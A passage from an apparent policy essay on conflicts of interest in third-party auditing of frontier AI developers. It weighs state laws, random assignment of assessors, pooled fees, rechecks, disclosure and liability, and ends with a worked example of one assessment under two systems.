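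Massachusetts may go further on payment. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) would require a yearly compliance audit and, at least every 120 days, an outside evaluation of the models themselves. The state's attorney general would have to provide public money or arrange pooled funding for evaluators, if the legislature grants the money. The developer could pay only if no such source existed. But the developer would still choose the evaluator, so a lenient firm could win work even if someone else paid.

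The Senate adopted the amendment and passed the wider bill in July, according to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026). The House version has no AI provisions. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that negotiators from the two chambers were still trying to agree in early December, with a deadline of January 5.

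California and New York require less. Large developers there must describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins contrasts with a duty to hire one. New York's bill originally required audits, but legislators removed the requirement after negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Congress, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would require outside audits of the largest developers every six months, Your AI Reference (2026) reports.

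Developers have made their own proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines five principles for federal legislation, which include testing and auditing, and "embedded evaluators" who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. These principles could work whether developers choose their evaluators or a public body assigns them. Anthropic's June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, specifies that developers themselves would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The framework would also let the government block or delay dangerous releases, according to Quartz (2026). An unfavorable report would then have real consequences, but developers would also have more reason to want a lenient evaluator.

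The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's framework specifies preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules, in far more detail than the institutions that would do the assessing.

### Keeping assessors out of the vote

Separating rule-writing from assessment addresses the conflict that arises when assessors help write the rules, but in AI the client may have more influence over the rules than the assessor does. Illinois developers write their own safety frameworks, and the auditor checks whether they follow them. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but a promise to retest a model "where appropriate" is easier to keep than a promise to retest it every month. A common minimum standard would help more than banning assessors from standards committees.

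Assessors have something to gain from such a standard. Some are already campaigning for rules about their own work under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement that encourages outside evaluation. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from careless competitors that undercut them. Both arguments are reasonable, but strict accreditation would also protect established firms from newcomers.

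Excluding assessors altogether would deprive a committee of expertise, and if it also excluded developers, it would lose most of the people who have tested a frontier model. Recusal on selected questions is more practical. For example, assessors who sell tests for cyberattack skills could explain how long a test takes but not vote on how often developers must buy one. Recusal can't stop an assessor from persuading colleagues before the vote, so the committee should also publish each comment with the name of the organization that made it.

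The evidence for recusal is thin. There is no known case of an assessor bending a security standard to win work, so nobody knows how much harm recusal would prevent. But it requires little effort and still lets assessors contribute their expertise.

### Advice, job offers and shares

Banning assessors from advising the clients they assess addresses the advice conflict. The ban should cover the whole firm, as CMMC's does, but AI assessors can't avoid advice entirely, because the Illinois law requires the audit report to include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance. A workable ban would let an assessor state in the report that a filter fails and suggest a remedy, but not sell the developer a new filter.

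Research on company auditors gives mixed support for banning firms from assessing clients they have advised. AI assessors are scarce, so such a ban could leave a developer with few to choose from. If only four firms can test a model for biological risks and three have advised its developer, a strict ban leaves one. Firms would therefore have to choose early which developers to advise and which to assess.

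Cooling-off periods extend the same idea to people. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends them both for developers' staff who become auditors and for auditors who join developers. Without them, an evaluator might soften a report in the hope of a job with the developer. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the employment check in AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If that reading is right, an evaluator could negotiate a salary with a developer while testing its model and still count as independent.

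A waiting period wouldn't remove the conflict of interest that shares create. Suppose a former employee holds $3 million of a developer's shares, and a critical report would lower the price by 2%. Writing the report would cost them $60,000, however long ago they left. Shares in a competitor would tempt them to be too harsh. The assessor should therefore keep anyone with a significant holding in the developer or a competitor off the team. Illinois bans financial interests between the developer and the audit firm, and requires the report to list individual conflicts, but it doesn't define "financial interest" or clearly bar an auditor who owns shares.

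None of the older schemes offers good evidence on how long a cooling-off period should last. Two years could cover several generations of models, so a former employee's inside knowledge might be out of date by then, though their friendships and job prospects might remain. A shorter ban on assessing a former employer, combined with a longer ban on taking a job with a developer one has assessed, would waste less expertise.

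### Assigning assessors and pooling their fees

Assigning assessors at random addresses the client-pays conflict by preventing clients from picking a lenient assessor. A public body would keep a list of qualified assessors, exclude those with a conflict and draw one at random. This safeguard has the best evidence of any discussed here. Audits in Gujarat became more accurate after a package of reforms that included random assignment, and city finances in Italy improved after auditors were chosen by lottery.

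The main objection is that the draw could select a team without the right expertise. An expert in software attacks may know little about pathogens, so the draw would have to be limited to specialists in the relevant field. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests subcontracting and consortia where one organization lacks the necessary range of expertise. The body could assign a consortium as a unit.

A small pool of qualified assessors is harder to fix. If eight firms are on the list but only four can test for biological risks, and two of those have conflicts, the draw is between two firms. The developer will know both and can court them in advance. A single fixed term of perhaps three years would give the assessor time to learn the developer's systems. It would also remove the hope of reappointment, which seems to have been part of the problem with auditors in Italy.

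Whoever controls the list could also abuse it. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and whose members have long worried about AI risk. Such ties may deserve disclosure, but officials shouldn't be able to remove an evaluator because they dislike its views. Published grounds for removal and a right of appeal would make such removals harder.

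Pooled payment also addresses the conflict that arises when developers pay their own assessors. In a hypothetical example, five developers each paying $6 million a year would create a $30 million fund, enough for ten assessments at $2.5 million each with $5 million left for rechecks. Contributions would have to be compulsory, since a dissatisfied developer could otherwise withdraw a fifth of the money.

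*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators and protect their independence. The bond-rating evidence supports changing who pays, but nobody has shown that pooled payment works without also assigning evaluators and rechecking their work.

Other sources of funding also have problems. A legislature can cut public funding. Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets evaluators' donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Anyone relying on a report should be able to find out about such stakes, even though a donor who holds one doesn't necessarily influence the report.

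### Rechecking the work

Repeat checks mainly help detect lax assessment, whether the cause is money, advice or poor skill. In one respect, they should be easier for AI than for a factory or a company network, because a developer can save an exact copy of the model, its settings and the surrounding software. A second assessor can then test the same system months later, and any differences between the two reports would come from the assessors or chance, not from changes in the system.

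The second assessor needs at least as much access as the first, and the developer may resist giving another firm its secrets. A public body could hold the copy, but it would then have to protect one of the most valuable files in the industry. Leaving the copy on the developer's computers, with a record of every change, is probably safer.

Planted faults give clearer evidence because the tester knows the right answer. A supervisor could order the developer to weaken one safeguard in the test copy without telling the assessor. The developer might tip off the assessor, so the supervisor's staff should choose the safeguard late and watch the developer make the change. A cheaper option is to plant a fault in a model that anyone can download and give it to every firm on the list. This would measure the firms' skill but not their independence, because no firm would risk losing a client over the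 result.

Random rechecks could not rank assessors because there would be too few assessments. The supervisor could instead recheck every assessment that supports a major release, and reward assessors for findings that others can reproduce rather than for agreeing with the recheck. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund studies of audit quality. Money from AI companies would need to be separated in the same way as assessment fees.

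### Reports, names and private warnings

Publishing reports addresses all three conflicts by letting outsiders examine the work. It also makes an assessor's reputation matter, because buyers can avoid developers that use careless assessors. Secrecy prevented this in the card terminal and paperclip case.

Illinois requires the auditor to list its staff and conflicts, explain its methods and have the lead auditor sign the report. The developer then publishes the report with redactions to protect trade secrets and security, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. But DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. A developer could remove an embarrassing finding by calling it a security risk, and the state might have no quick way to check.

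Some secrecy is necessary, since a full report could help attackers bypass a safeguard. The public version should still always include the scope, the access the assessor asked for and didn't get, and the overall conclusion, and a supervisor should read the rest. As a useful extra check, the Massachusetts amendment would have evaluators publish their own reports and judge whether the developer's redactions to its risk report were appropriate.

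Protected reporting helps when an assessor is afraid to put something in the assessment report. FedRAMP reportedly learned of such problems through a private channel, but agencies kept seeing the favourable reports. Anonymity would protect AI assessors less, because a developer with one outside evaluator will guess who complained. A ban on retaliation is therefore more useful, and it should cover reduced access as well as lost fees. The supervisor should also have to correct the public report when a warning proves right.

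Illinois has confidential reporting channels and protection for employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's definition of a protected employee doesn't mention outside auditors. The Massachusetts amendment would forbid a developer to discriminate against "any person" who makes a protected disclosure, which could include auditors.

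### Punishing a lax assessor

Licence withdrawal raises the loss from being caught (L in the earlier model), though it doesn't remove any of the conflicts. Supervision of company auditors seems to improve their work, which suggests that the threat of withdrawal can matter. The threat is less credible when assessors are scarce. If a country has three qualified firms, revoking one licence removes a third of its capacity and may delay every developer's next release. The supervisor then has the same reason to overlook failings that FedRAMP had with GCC High.

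Smaller penalties would be easier to use. A supervisor could suspend the lead assessor, publish the failed recheck or bar the firm from one kind of test. It could also train reserve teams at universities or government institutes before it needs them. The delay in Illinois should help a little because it leaves about a year and a half to build auditing expertise, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

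Liability also raises L, but it is poorly suited to the largest AI risks. Illinois defines a catastrophe as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An assessor paid $2 million could not cover damages on that scale, and if its contract capped liability at the fee, it would pay at most 0.2% of a $1 billion loss. Requiring a cap of at least several times the fee, backed by insurance, would deter carelessness better without driving every small firm out of business.

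State enforcement won't necessarily help victims. MultiState notes that only attorneys general can enforce the California, New York and Illinois laws, so individuals can't sue under them, though they may still have claims under ordinary negligence law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that complying with new AI rules shouldn't protect developers from such claims. If it did, a developer might value a lenient assessment mainly as a legal defence. The Center for Democracy and Technology similarly warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly built assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

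Too much liability could make assessors fill reports with warnings that protect only themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends limited legal protection for auditors and researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices. That would be a fair compromise if those practices existed, but experts still disagree about what good practice is, so a court can't easily decide whether an assessor followed it.

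### An auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, combines several of these safeguards. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and urgent work on alternatives to payment by the client. It also proposes a public-interest non-profit to act as an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that inspects US company auditors. The non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards.

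The paper defines four assurance levels, so that readers can tell how much an auditor had to take on trust. The first roughly matches today's best assessments. The second, a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on their own statements. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the developer, but the paper considers the top two levels infeasible for now. These labels would make it harder to sell a brief test as a full audit. A developer could still choose a low level, so the rules would have to set a minimum for each kind of model.

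Many of the paper's authors work for organizations with a stake in the subject. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce evaluate AI models, while AIUC and UL Solutions sell certification. The paper notes that its authors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Its proposals to put audits into government purchasing rules would create more work for these organizations, so those proposals should have independent support. The paper also proposes disclosure, cooling-off periods and a body that can withdraw accreditation. Self-interest is a less likely explanation for these measures because they mostly restrict auditors, although accreditation could also keep out rivals.

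The new body would compete with developers and assessors for the same experts, probably at lower pay, and its staff might hope to join a developer later. FedRAMP's small staff struggled to review one complicated product. Government approval of the standards would give the body authority, but it would also let officials who want quick access to a new model pressure it. Secure funding, long terms for the body's leaders, published reasons for each decision and a ban on promoting the models it supervises would reduce these risks.

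Embedded evaluators could supply some of the missing knowledge, since they see more than a visitor who tests a finished model. Anthropic has begun working with them voluntarily, according to Amodei. But Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether the company's approach will produce meaningful oversight. A developer can withdraw voluntary access, and an evaluator who works beside its staff every day may start to share their assumptions. Regular rotation and a supervisor outside the company would help with both problems but would sacrifice some of the knowledge the evaluator has gained.

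### One assessment under two systems

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model and says its safeguards stop the model from helping people attack power grids.

| | Client choice | Assignment from a qualified pool |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The developer picks one of three bidders | Software draws from firms with the right skills and no conflict |
| Money | The developer pays $2 million | A compulsory fund pays $2 million |
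| Access | Two weeks, on the developer's terms | Six weeks, on terms set by the supervisor |
| Findings | The draft goes to the developer | The draft goes to the developer and the supervisor on the same day |
| Disputes | The two firms negotiate | An independent panel repeats the disputed test |

Suppose a developer chooses its own assessor, and the assessor asks for a version of the model without its safeguards to see what an attacker could gain by removing them. The developer refuses. The assessor could decline the job, but another bidder would probably take it, so the assessor accepts. It tests the protected version and gets dangerous help in 3 of 200 attempts.

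A developer might ask its assessor to call a weakness "limited", arguing that real attackers wouldn't find the prompts that exploit it. If a strict report has a 30% chance of losing the assessor next year's $2 million contract, it costs the assessor $600,000 on average. If being caught would cost the assessor $4 million, a lenient report is more profitable when the chance of being caught is below 15%. The real chance may well be lower, since nobody has agreed on what "limited" means and no one else can repeat the test. An honest assessor might refuse anyway, but it would have nobody to appeal to, and the developer could offer it less access next time.

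Under assignment, software draws the assessor from a pool of eight firms. Three are excluded because they can't test for this kind of attack, one because it has advised the developer, and one because it can't assemble a team that holds no shares in the developer. The firm drawn from the remaining three spends its first two weeks learning the developer's systems, which leaves four weeks for testing. A firm that the developer had used for years might have started testing on the first day.

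The developer again refuses to provide the version without safeguards. This time the assessor reports the refusal to the supervisor, which pauses the review period until the developer complies. Each week of delay now costs the developer money, so it has a reason to cooperate. The arrangement works only if the supervisor is willing to delay the release. If government agencies are waiting for the model, officials may press the supervisor to accept an incomplete test.

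The assessor gets dangerous help from the protected version in the same 3 of 200 attempts. The developer can't dismiss the assessor, but might persuade the supervisor to drop it from the pool. If a strict report creates a 3% chance of being dropped, and the firm would then lose $2 million in future work, strictness costs it $60,000 on average. Leniency now pays only if the chance of discovery is below 1.5%, and a panel that can repeat the test should make discovery much more likely than that.

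The developer gets ten days to correct factual errors, and the supervisor sees every change between the draft and the final report. The developer appeals, saying the three successes came from a faulty test. Two experts with no ties to the developer or the assessor repeat the test on the saved copy. They make 600 attempts because, if the true success rate is 1.5%, they would have about a 5% chance of seeing no successes in 200. With 600 attempts, that chance falls to about one in 9,000.

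The panel can settle how often the safeguard fails, but not whether a 1.5% failure rate is acceptable. The standard has to set the maximum acceptable rate before the test, or the developer and the supervisor will argue about it when both may want the model released. If the supervisor allows the release despite the finding, it should publish its reasons next to the assessor's conclusion. The assessor should also have a right to appeal if the supervisor's public summary understates the finding.
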